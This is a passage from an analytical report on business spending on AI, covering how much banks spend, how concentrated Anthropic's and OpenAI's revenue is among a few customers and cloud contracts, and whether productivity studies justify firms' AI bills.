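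The British figure comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority. In the survey, 75% of firms were using AI, up from 58% in 2022. But foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI developers sell, made up only 17% of reported uses. Most of the rest were presumably older machine learning, such as systems that flag suspicious card payments. A bank can run hundreds of these without buying any tokens, so high adoption in finance doesn't necessarily bring high spending on AI developers' models. The survey is now two years old, and the two regulators have begun a new one that also asks about agents. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, expects the results by the end of 2026.

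The 95% figure is from *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers* by PYMNTS, a trade publisher that covers payments. Eighty percent of the firms in its survey expected to spend more on AI over the next year, and none expected to spend less. But PYMNTS says finance could become a concentrated heavy spender, not that it already is one.

In the Census data, neither finance nor information had a statistically significant change in adoption between December and May. Spending could still have risen, because most of its recent growth came from larger bills for existing customers. Surveys of workers also place finance near the top for AI use. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that employees in finance and professional services use generative AI at work more than those in the other large industries it compares, although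 use grew fastest in manufacturing.

### Why an estimate for finance can exceed Menlo's total

The largest dollar figure for the industry comes from *US AI is reshaping the composition of enterprise tech spending* (2026), by the forecasting company Oxford Economics. It estimates that finance, IT and professional services in the United States each spent more than $40 billion on AI in 2025. Menlo's figure for all industries that year was $33 billion.

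Besides models and applications, Oxford Economics counts cloud services, devices, telecoms and IT services, which include contractors who install AI systems and connect them to a company's data. IT services alone came to about $85 billion in 2025, more than two and a half times Menlo's estimate for the entire market. If a bank pays $2 million for tokens, $1 million to store the necessary data in the cloud and $5 million to a consulting firm that connects the model to the bank's customer records, it has spent $2 million on AI by Menlo's definition and $8 million by Oxford Economics' definition.

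The forecast for 2030 shows how broad the second definition is. Oxford Economics expects American businesses to spend more than $1.75 trillion on AI that year, or 22% of their technology spending, which implies total technology spending of about $8 trillion. Other forecasters use narrower definitions. In *Banking's AI reckoning*, SAS, which sells analytics software to banks, cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that financial firms will spend more than $67 billion on AI by 2028. Oxford Economics forecasts that AI spending overall will grow by at least 30% a year. At 30%, its figure for American finance would reach $88 billion by 2028.

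The estimate is more useful for finance's share of spending than for the dollar amount. Oxford Economics puts all American enterprise AI spending at $230 billion, so finance accounts for at least 17%. At that share of Menlo's current rate of $176.8 billion, financial firms would be spending about $30 billion a year on models and applications. This rough figure is probably too high, because technology companies are likely to account for a larger share of token purchases than of consulting contracts.

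Even the generous figure of $30 billion, which includes everything financial firms buy, is less than the $34 billion that Menlo counts for coding tools alone. SemiAnalysis's estimate for coding is several times larger. Payment records also support the coding figures, while the finance figure applies one producer's percentage to another's total. Finance is plausibly one of the two or three biggest industries among AI's customers, but there is little evidence that financial work is a second source of revenue on the scale of coding.

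### What banks disclose

Individual banks' accounts don't show how much the industry spends on AI because few of them separate it from other technology. Only 12 of the world's 50 largest banks can say how much they spend on AI, according to a Bloomberg story published by InfoMoney, *Bancos deram cheque em branco para IA e agora tentam conter gastos* (2026). The available figures measure different things.

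| Bank or survey | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $19.8bn in 2026 | All technology |
| Bank of America | $400m | 130 to 140 AI projects |
| Crédit Agricole | €500m through 2028 | Planned investment in AI |
| Banks surveyed by KPMG, early 2026 | $177m on average | Projected AI spending |

JPMorgan's budget covers much more than AI. In JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026), Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer, attributed the 10% increase partly to ordinary inflation, higher use of cloud services and $1.2 billion more for major projects, of which AI is only one kind. Another part of the increase comes from higher prices for computer memory, which is in short supply because the AI boom has driven data-centre construction. That part doesn't pay for any AI at the bank. Financial Planning's *JPMorgan invests for new age of competition amid AI fears* reports that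 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, said the bank's investment in AI is difficult to measure.

PYMNTS's *Banks Stop Counting AI Hours and Start Counting Returns* (2026) reports that Bank of America plans to double its AI budget next year. The bank's AI projects cost about $3 million each on average, so the budget is spread across many modest systems. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), average projected spending on AI rose by a third in one quarter, from $133 million. These are projections rather than actual payments, and KPMG sells advice on AI to banks.

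Token bills are rising quickly at some banks. Mousavizadeh and Ayles's *Time to pay the AI piper* (2026) reports that token use at the Canadian bank RBC rose 500% in a year. Their company, Evident, ranks banks on their use of AI and runs events for bank executives. In Semafor's *AI token costs are exceeding some employees' salaries* (2026), Zachery Anderson, the data chief of JPMorgan's payments division, said that some employees were spending more on tokens than they earned. He didn't say how many, so the average bill could still be small.

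By July, JPMorgan was advising staff to think twice about their AI use, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Wants Employees to Go Easy on AI Usage* (2026). 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees' AI Use Because It's Too Expensive*, which draws on leaked messages and internal documents, includes Citi among the companies trying to limit costs.

Comparable dollar figures for insurers and trading firms are hard to find. Some of their spending goes through specialised suppliers such as Taktile, a start-up whose agents approve loans and pay insurance claims. Its customers include the insurer Allianz.

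### Checking customers, writing code and doing research

Before opening an account for a company, a bank has to establish who owns and runs the company, a process banks call "know your customer". Staff collect documents, copy details into an application and look for gaps or contradictions. Mousavizadeh and Ayles describe two agents that BNP Paribas is testing for this work in Belgium. One extracts the client's information and fills in the application, and the other checks the file for consistency and completeness before it goes to the back office. The client deals only with a human relationship manager, who stays in control of the file.

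Three engineers from the bank and three from Mistral, a French AI developer, built the tool in 12 weeks. Sophie Heller, who chose the project, said work that used to take weeks now takes days, but the tool is still in trial and other teams at BNP Paribas are testing rivals. The bank uses its own chips to run the smallest Mistral models that can do the job. Processing more customers would therefore use more of the bank's own computing and add nothing to the token revenue of Anthropic or OpenAI.

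Coding is probably a larger expense. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026) report in *Bank Full Monty* that AI generates more than 60% of new code at the American bank BNY, up from 40% in the first quarter, and 35% at Britain's NatWest. At the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, it writes almost every line. These figures are shares of code, and no bank in this group has published the share of its AI spending that goes to coding.

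Old software gives banks an unusual reason to buy coding tools. According to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco's 98% Rewrite* (2026), banks spend up to 85% of their IT budgets keeping decades-old systems running. An agent that rewrites old programs in modern code could reduce that cost, and the bank can test each new program by checking whether it gives the same answers as the old one. Barnum said JPMorgan had shifted its modernisation work from infrastructure to application code and data.

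Reviewing the code is harder. Before AI, a named engineer was responsible for each change and got the call at night if it failed. Padraic Gilbert, a data engineer at JPMorgan, points out that an agent faces no consequences for its mistakes, so the bank has to rely entirely on its own system of checks. As agents write more code, the people and programs that check it have more work to do.

Research and analysis could eventually use as many tokens as coding. CIBC, another Canadian bank, is testing an assistant that builds spreadsheets, prepares presentations and carries out research. Some tasks have run for four hours and used 10 million to 100 million tokens, compared with 2.7 million for the Ansible repair. At Ramp's average price of 56 cents per million tokens, that would cost $5.60 to $56 per task. CIBC's software classifies each request and, instead of letting the user choose, picks the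 model that should do the job best and most cheaply.

AI agents are still uncommon in banking. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), in *AI Ozempic*, found that they make up about 11% of the AI uses that 50 large banks have made public. If analysts routinely used agents for longer tasks, the case for finance as a second centre of AI spending, alongside coding, would be much stronger.

### What attracts banks to AI and what slows them down

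Even the CIBC tasks can be worth the cost because bank staff are expensive. An analyst who costs a bank $200,000 a year costs about $100 an hour, so a $56 task pays for itself if it saves 34 minutes after subtracting the time needed to check the result. Banks can also afford to experiment. JPMorgan's technology budget is about 19% of its expected expenses for the year, and a project the size of Bank of America's average would be a tiny share of that budget.

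Most financial records are already digital, and banks hold decades of them. JPMorgan's chief operating officer calls the bank's data a competitive advantage in her *Letter to Shareholders* (Piepszak, 2026), and lists credit, fraud and personalised service among the areas where AI already brings measurable value. The bank still opens and scans roughly 480 million paper documents and checks a year, though.

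Regulation makes all of this more expensive to adopt. Supervisors expect a bank to test a model before relying on it, document its limits and monitor its results, and they treat model errors as a separate risk. Language models are awkward to assess this way because the same question can produce different answers and a supplier can change the version. The banks in KPMG's survey named misuse by bad actors, data security, privacy and regulatory risk as the main limits on expansion.

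Lloyds, a British bank, had to adapt a common method of saving computing called speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts an answer and a larger one accepts or corrects it piece by piece. This is quicker than having the larger model write everything, but Lloyds also wanted to know why the larger model had accepted each piece, so its engineers built a version that records every decision for later inspection. At its strictest setting, this version was about three times as fast as a single model in a test on customer complaints, and at a looser setting it was almost five times as fast.

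Banks also keep people in the process because they are liable if an agent wrongly rejects a mortgage or approves a criminal's account. The Singaporean bank OCBC is giving wealthy clients AI avatars that can answer questions about their investments, but fixed rules limit what the avatars can discuss, and a human manager handles anything else. The bank is hiring 600 more of those managers. Agents do not yet trade or move customers' money on their own at any scale. The Bank of England is considering whether autonomous trading needs a "kill switch", and India's central bank has proposed making such switches compulsory.

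Some banks are also moving away from outside models because of concerns about cost and confidentiality. Bill Demchak, the chief executive of the American bank PNC, said the bank would have its own chips and rely less on tokens from outside providers. A bank that does this may still spend heavily on AI, but more of the money goes to hardware suppliers and its own engineers, and less to AI developers.

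## How much of the revenue comes from a few connected companies?

The heavy spenders in technology and finance are a very small group. Kharazian found that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's records account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic in those records. On average, a company in that 1% pays the two developers about 400 times as much as a company outside it. Kharazian called this "a level of concentration risk unseen in any other software category we track", according to PYMNTS.

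Revenue is similarly concentrated at the next step in the chain, where OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the business that cloud providers expect in the coming years. Some investors also own stakes in several companies in the chain, so money they invest in a customer can be spent with a developer and raise the value of their other holdings.

### The heaviest spenders

Ramp measures how intensively firms use AI by dividing their spending by their number of employees.

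| Firms, ranked by AI spending per employee | Per employee per month, earlier in 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,450 | $10,200 | 37% |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 | 31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | 43% |

The earlier figures come from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which covered more than 70,000 American businesses. Spending rose by similar proportions at all three levels, so the proportional gap between the heaviest spenders and the others has not grown much. In dollars, the heaviest spenders added about $2,750 per employee. The median firm added $5 and still spends about as much per employee as one basic subscription costs.

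Ranking firms by spending per employee favours small ones. A start-up with five engineers and a monthly bill of $10,200 each spends $612,000 a year. A company with 2,000 employees and a monthly bill of $801 each spends $19.2 million a year but falls outside the top 1%. If Ramp used this ranking for its 80% finding, the top 1% must include some fairly large companies. If it ranked firms by total spending, the finding covers a different set of firms from the table.

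The 80% figure covers payments by Ramp's customers, which are more likely than American firms in general to be young technology companies. It also excludes consumer spending. SemiAnalysis estimated that businesses supply more than 90% of Anthropic's revenue and 60% of OpenAI's. If Ramp's customers were typical, the top 1% of businesses would provide at least 72% of Anthropic's total revenue and 48% of OpenAI's.

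Anthropic's accounts can be used to roughly check the estimate from Ramp's data. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that just over 11,900 customers who each paid at least $100,000 over the twelve months to September brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26%. The 74% is close to the Ramp estimate, although the two methods define a large customer differently.

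*AI交易裂缝扩大*, a Chinese news report by 许, cites an estimate that looks much lower. The data company YipitData calculated that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers supplied 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. This can't refer to all of Anthropic's customers, because 1% of 40 million is 400,000, which would include all 11,900 large accounts and so provide at least 74% of the revenue. YipitData probably measured a narrower set of customers that leaves out many of the biggest. If that set stayed the same, the rise from 25% to 46% is more informative than either figure.

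OpenAI publishes less about its customers. According to PYMNTS, the company said that more than 9,000 organisations had each processed over 10 billion tokens and nearly 200 had each processed over 1 trillion. At the recent average of 56 cents per million tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $5,600 and 1 trillion cost $560,000. These counts don't show how much of OpenAI's revenue depends on its largest customers.

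OpenAI and Anthropic also share many of their biggest customers. Ramp found that the heaviest spenders buy from several AI suppliers at once, so a cut in their budgets would hurt both companies.

### Anthropic's largest customers

According to Anthropic's prospectus, two customers each supplied 12% of the company's revenue in 2025 (described in McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). Revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, so each paid about $550 million. Anthropic did not name them.

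The two customers may be Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In August 2025, VentureBeat cited unnamed sources saying that these two coding products brought Anthropic about $1.2 billion a year. PYMNTS repeats the names as fact, but 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, describes them as a guess by some investors. Two customers at 12% of revenue each would have paid about $1.1 billion over the year, which is close to VentureBeat's figure, but Anthropic has not confirmed the names.

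If it is right, the risk differs from what the 12% figure suggests. Cursor and Copilot resell Anthropic's models to many programmers and employers, so demand for the final product is spread widely. But both also offer models from Anthropic's competitors, so either company could move a large part of its users' work to another developer, even if those users were still just as interested in AI. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has a large investment in OpenAI.

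Anthropic's dependence on its biggest accounts has since fallen. From January to September 2026, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. According to Sacra, the five largest supplied 21% in the third quarter, which implies roughly 29% in the first half of the year if they were the same companies. The five largest customers still paid about $8.3 billion of the $33.2 billion nine-month total, almost twice what all of Anthropic's customers paid in 2025.

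Anthropic also relies on a few companies to reach its customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's customers are the businesses that buy there, not the three marketplace owners. But the same three companies supply much of Anthropic's computing and sell competing AI products, and Amazon and Google are among its main investors. A serious dispute with any of them could disrupt both sales and computing at once.

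### The developers' share of the cloud providers' backlogs

A cloud provider's backlog is the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. Investors treat it as evidence that customers will use the data centres now under construction. When an AI developer commits to buy computing, the provider counts most of that commitment in its backlog, so a few very large commitments can make up much of the total.

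The figures for OpenAI are older than those for Anthropic. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts. Oracle reported a backlog of $523 billion in December 2025, and press reports had put its contract with OpenAI at about $300 billion. The Anthropic figures come from a draft of its prospectus, which Dina (2026) describes in *We must pay Google the difference*.

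| Cloud provider | Developer | Size of contracts | Share of the provider's backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | about $280bn | about 45% (January 2026) |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $31.4bn | about 5% of the same total |
| Oracle | OpenAI | about $300bn | more than half (December 2025) |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | $111.1bn | not disclosed |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $110bn | not disclosed |

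On these figures, two developers accounted for about half of Microsoft's backlog, and one accounted for more than half of Oracle's. The shares for Alphabet and Amazon are harder to work out because both companies include their Anthropic contracts in much larger totals. All of these amounts have probably changed. According to Kahn, Anthropic had promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI by late October, compared with about $337 billion for the same four in the September draft.

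About 80% of the $518 billion of commitments in the draft either cannot be cancelled or must be paid regardless of how much computing Anthropic uses. Anthropic wrote of its contract with Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Its agreements with Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, are mostly cancellable, so a careful investor would give them less weight than the Google contract.

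If an AI developer stops paying under a contract that cannot be cancelled, the cloud provider can sue, but it cannot recover money the developer does not have. The providers' backlogs therefore depend indirectly on the same heavy spenders that supply most of the developers' business revenue. OpenAI's consumer subscriptions reduce that dependence for Microsoft and Oracle, but Anthropic has much less consumer income.

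### An investor, a start-up and a developer

Telecoms suppliers used circular financing in the 1990s, when they lent customers the money to buy their equipment. In the AI industry, the funding often takes the form of shares instead of loans, and it can come from an investor that owns part of the supplier.

许 traces one chain that runs through Cursor. In November 2025, Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, raised $2.3 billion at a valuation of $29.3 billion. The investment firms Accel and Coatue led the funding, and Nvidia and Google also took part. Cursor buys tokens from Anthropic, which records the payments as revenue. Three months later, Coatue and GIC, a Singaporean state fund, led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic, and Nvidia invested again. Part of Coatue's money could therefore reach Anthropic through Cursor and support the value of Coatue's Anthropic shares.

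A hypothetical start-up illustrates how AI companies' revenue from start-ups can depend on investors. It collects $60 million a year from programmers and $40 million from an investor, and spends $20 million on wages and $80 million on tokens.

| | With the investor's money | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by programmers | $60m | $60m |
| Paid by the investor | $40m | – |
| Wages | $20m | $20m |
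| Tokens bought from the developer | $80m | $40m |

All $80 million is real revenue for the developer, which delivered tokens that programmers used to write software. But when the investor stops paying, the start-up can afford only half as many tokens, even though no programmers have left. To keep buying the same amount, it would have to raise its prices by two-thirds, and some programmers would then leave.

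Cursor's accounts are private, so outsiders can't fill in this table for it. The November investment probably played a small part in Anthropic's 2025 results, because most of the year had already passed and Cursor had long had substantial sales of its own. The chain matters more for 2026 and later years, when a start-up with $2.3 billion in the bank can afford to sell tokens for less than they cost.

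Whether an investor gains from such a chain depends on the size of its stake in the developer. In October, McEachran reported that Anthropic was expected to go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The lower figure is about 22 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. If that ratio held, each extra dollar of yearly revenue would add about $22 to the company's value. If an investor gave a start-up a dollar to spend on Anthropic's tokens, a 1% stake would gain only 22 cents in value, while a 14% stake would gain about $3.

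Google is close to that position. It invested in Cursor and reportedly owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to The State of AI. There is no evidence that Google invested in Cursor for this reason, and Cursor also buys Google's own models. Shareholders would also probably pay less for revenue if they knew it depended on an investor's subsidy. But the sums show why revenue from a connected company deserves a closer look when investors value a developer at many times its sales.

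### A cloud provider that invests in its customer

Amazon's relationship with Anthropic is a more direct example. InterCapital, an investment firm, reports that Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, alongside Anthropic's ten-year commitment to Amazon's cloud business. If Amazon invests the full $25 billion and Anthropic spends it all on Amazon's services, Amazon will have funded about 23% of a $110 billion contract, or a little more than the first two years of spending at an even pace.

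Amazon records the $25 billion it pays for shares as an investment rather than a cost, and records the same money as revenue when Anthropic returns it in exchange for computing. Amazon has earned that revenue, because it has to provide chips, electricity and staff. But the first $25 billion only returns the cash Amazon paid out, and Amazon still has to cover the costs of providing the service. Only the remaining $85 billion comes from outside Amazon.

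The shares can also raise the investor's reported profit. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which one investor recorded gains of about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, after later funding rounds raised the price of its Anthropic stock. The shares were non-voting, a type that Anthropic says is held mainly by "strategic business partners". The investor had not sold them, so a fall in Anthropic's value would reverse the gain. A partner that also supplies computing could then lose part of its backlog and part of its investment at the same time. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 14% stake would be worth $210 billion to Google, nearly twice the $111.1 billion that Anthropic owed it for computing according to the draft prospectus.

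New funding matters much less to Anthropic now than it did in 2025. In the first half of 2026, customers' payments covered its bills from Amazon and its other suppliers, including the bills for research computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Anthropic has therefore spent a net total of about $10 billion of its investors' money since it was founded.

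Cape Fear Advisors uses figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. These payments exceeded OpenAI's revenue, so it would have needed investors' money to cover them even if it had no other costs. Microsoft was one of those investors and had put about $13 billion into OpenAI over several years.

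If new funding had stopped, OpenAI could have used its savings for a while, then cut its research on future models. Microsoft would then have lost revenue even if every ChatGPT subscriber had stayed. The main difference between the two developers is that some of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI in 2025 existed only because investors were willing to pay for research, while Anthropic's customers now pay for most of what it buys. A developer that grows fast enough can move from relying on investors to relying on customers. Anthropic itself lost $8.06 billion on operations in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

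### The case for not worrying about concentration

Azhar (2026), who writes about technology for investors and executives, concludes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that customer concentration is not a major issue for Anthropic. Azhar sees the company as a business with satisfied customers and plenty of cash, and the prospectus contains good evidence for this view.

By September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers paying over $100,000 a year, up from just over 950 a year earlier. This roughly twelvefold increase was a little less than the roughly fourteenfold growth in its revenue in the first half of the year, so most of the growth came with a broader base of large accounts. These customers paid $2.2 million each on average.

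Losing any one customer would not do lasting damage. A customer at the 10% limit would have paid Anthropic about $1.7 billion in the third quarter, when its revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the quarter before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss that quarter, but its $131 billion of cash would cover losses of that size for decades.

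New markets are also often concentrated because a product sells first to the people who benefit most from it. Programmers could use agents earlier than other workers, and young technology companies had fewer rules and old systems to work around. If other industries follow, the heaviest spenders' share of revenue will fall without any of them spending less. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic. Two customers once supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue, but the rest of its business was growing more than elevenfold a year, according to VentureBeat, and within a year it took five customers to make up the same share.

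The number of large accounts could also grow a lot. The investment manager Ram Ahluwalia told Parekh that the consulting firm McKinsey probably has more clients paying $1 million than Anthropic does. Parekh called the 12,000 large customers "nothing", though not as a criticism.

These are strong arguments against the fear that one or two customers could sink Anthropic, but they are less reassuring about the risk of many customers cutting their spending at the same time. Azhar also says the prospectus leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing fast enough to pay for the computing it has promised to buy.

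### Why correlation matters more than the number of customers

Having many customers makes a developer safer only if those customers do not all change their spending together. Kharazian describes the top 1% as "highly correlated" because most of them are venture-backed companies in the same few sectors.

Suppose that a developer has *n* customers of equal size, and that each customer's spending typically rises or falls by 40% a year around its trend. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two customers, which is 0 if their spending is unrelated and 1 if it always moves together. The typical change in the developer's total revenue is then:

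40% × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *ρ*)

| Number of customers | Typical change in revenue if *ρ* = 0 | Typical change if *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6% | 24.3% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 21.9% |

Growing from 10 to 1,000 customers removes nearly all of the risk if the customers are unrelated, but only a tenth of it if their correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, no number of customers could bring the typical change much below 21.9%, so ten unrelated customers would be safer than 1,000 correlated ones. Ramp has not published a measured correlation, so 0.3 is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any value well above zero.

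Venture funding is the most obvious thing the heavy spenders have in common. 许 cites Ramp data showing that venture-backed start-ups spend $76 per employee per month on AI, more than ten times as much as companies owned by private equity funds, which usually expect profits sooner. Many start-ups spend more than they earn and rely on raising money every year or two. If investors became more cautious, thousands of start-ups would have to save cash at about the same time, and they could cut their token bills more easily than their staff.

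If the top 1% cut their AI spending by 30%, a developer that received 80% of its business revenue from them would lose 24% of that revenue. That is about as bad for Anthropic as losing its five largest customers. To make up the difference, all the other businesses together would have to more than double their spending.

Start-ups might make a cut of this size just by moving simple tasks to cheaper models and no longer running agents overnight, even if none of them failed and no customer became unhappy with AI. The cut would reach the developers both directly and through independent coding tools, which buy the developers' tokens and sell to many of the same start-ups.

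A better model from a competitor could also lead many customers to switch at once. Azhar found that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, which suggests that customers move quickly to the newest models. Mowshowitz attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's. Heavy spenders that already use several suppliers can switch more easily than firms with a single subscription.

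When customers switch from Anthropic to OpenAI, Microsoft loses little because it supplies computing to both, while Amazon and Alphabet have more to lose because of their large contracts with Anthropic and their stakes in it. A fall in venture funding would reduce the income of both developers, so no cloud provider could avoid the loss by serving a different developer.

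## Do the companies that pay for AI get their money back?

The heaviest spenders can cut their AI bills quickly, because most of them pay by usage and many can leave at short notice. Whether they do depends mainly on whether AI earns them more than it costs. A company can buy AI for a while to keep up with competitors or learn what the tools can do, but its finance department will eventually ask what the money brought in. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that Uber spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and that its chief operating officer said the link between tokens and new features "is not there yet".

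That link is hard to measure because companies and their staff choose how much AI to use. An engineer who already writes a lot of code may also be the first to try a new tool, so comparing users with non-users mixes the tool's effect with existing differences between people. Economists call this problem selection. A randomised trial avoids it by assigning the tool at random, but most of the evidence on recent tools comes from companies' own records, where selection is always a possible explanation for the results.

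### The break-even rule

AI pays for itself when the proportional gain in a worker's output, *g*, is larger than the cost of the AI, *A*, divided by the cost of the worker, *W*:

*g* > *A* ÷ *W*

An engineer who costs $200,000 a year and uses $20,000 worth of AI has to produce at least 10% more for the company to get its money back. This assumes that the engineer's output is worth exactly what the engineer costs.

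*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports an average salary of $125,683 at the firms that spend the most on AI per employee. The average covers all kinds of staff and leaves out benefits and payroll taxes, so an engineer's full cost is probably higher. The table uses both this salary and an assumed full cost of $200,000, with Ramp's spending figures for October 2026.

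| Firms, ranked by AI spending per employee | AI cost per employee per month | Gain needed if a worker costs $125,683 a year | Gain needed if a worker costs $200,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $10,200 | 97% | 61% |
| Top 10% | $801 | 7.6% | 4.8% |
| Median firm | $16.32 | 0.16% | 0.10% |

At the median firm, AI pays for itself if it saves each employee two to four minutes in a 40-hour week, which almost any useful tool would do. At the top 1% of firms, AI would have to raise each employee's output by at least 61% to pay for itself.

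Some of the top firms may need a smaller gain than that. Staff at a very profitable company produce more than they cost, and if their output is worth twice their pay, the gain needed is half as large. Some of the tokens also go into products that the company sells. A start-up with five employees and a popular coding assistant could easily spend $10,200 per employee on tokens for its customers. It gets that money back if customers' fees exceed the cost of serving them, however productive its employees are. Ramp's figures don't separate tokens used by staff from tokens used in products, so the 61% applies only to firms that buy tokens for their own work.

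### What randomised trials found

The early trials tested tools that suggest the next lines of code as a programmer types. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company, in which 4,867 programmers completed 26% more tasks on average. Less experienced programmers gained the most.

A much smaller trial became better known because it found the opposite. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected to be 20 to 24% faster. People still quote this result, but the tools in the trial are now more than a year and a half old.

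METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including 10 from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 returning programmers and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both margins of error include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the trial's design no longer worked. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed work where AI probably helped most. Other programmers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

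Programmers' refusal to work without AI at $50 an hour shows that they value it, but not how much more their employers would get for their money, because a tool can make work more pleasant without making it much faster.

### What companies' own records show

Field studies usually measure a programmer's output in commits, which are saved sets of changes to the code, or pull requests, which are proposals to add changes to a shared program. The changes are merged when somebody accepts the proposal. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures related to productivity in the literature, of which a typical study used five. They found that the evidence doesn't yet support simple conclusions.

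*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or a similar GitHub Copilot tool in January 2026. Over the next four months, they merged 24% more pull requests than predicted from the output of engineers who didn't use the tools (margin of error 14.5% to 33.7%). The same calculation with a false starting date, before the tools arrived, showed no effect, which makes it less likely that the adopters were already increasing their output faster than non-users.

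The same engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used the tools on at least five days than in weeks when they didn't use them. This doesn't show that the tools caused the difference, because engineers probably also use them more in weeks when they have a lot of code to write. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 programmers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to double their merged pull requests within a year. Early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI, so the study compares each programmer with their own past output. Output rose by about 12% when programmers started using AI and by about 50% once they had built up experience. The company came close to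 its target in the tenth month.

Each reviewer at the company then had about twice as many pull requests to check, and people increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes the company later had to undo stayed about the same. The gains were largest in newer code and almost absent in old code, which is a bad sign for banks that want agents to work on decades-old systems. The company set no limit on token use and was unusually keen on AI, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound.

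More code is worth paying for only if it leads to better or more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar programmers from a year earlier. Those who had adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved changes to code). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (finished versions of a program).

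Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still control. Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and can review twelve. If an agent helps it write thirty, the team can release only twelve, 20% more than before. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but people's total use of new apps didn't. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, which accounts for much of what businesses pay engineers to write.

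Programmers' own estimates are higher than most of these results. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they produced. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median answers were three times the speed but 1.4 to 2 times the value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than the rest.

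For an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, the break-even rule gives the largest monthly AI bill that each result would justify.

| Result | Gain | Monthly AI bill it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests on first using AI (He and colleagues) | 12% | $2,000 |
| Merged pull requests at Microsoft (Murphy-Hill and colleagues) | 24% | $4,000 |
| Software releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 30% | $5,000 |
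| Pull requests after long use (He and colleagues) | 50% | $8,300 |
| Value of work, in workers' own estimates (METR's survey) | 40–100% | $6,700–$16,700 |
| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 180% | $30,000 |

The average cost of Claude Code, $150 to $250 a month, is far below every figure in the table. Even if selection accounted for most of the 12% gain, an ordinary subscription would still pay for itself. But only the gains based on workers' own estimates and on the count of commits would cover the $10,200 that the top 1% of firms spend, and these are the two weakest measures of what an employer gets.

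### What the next dollar of AI buys

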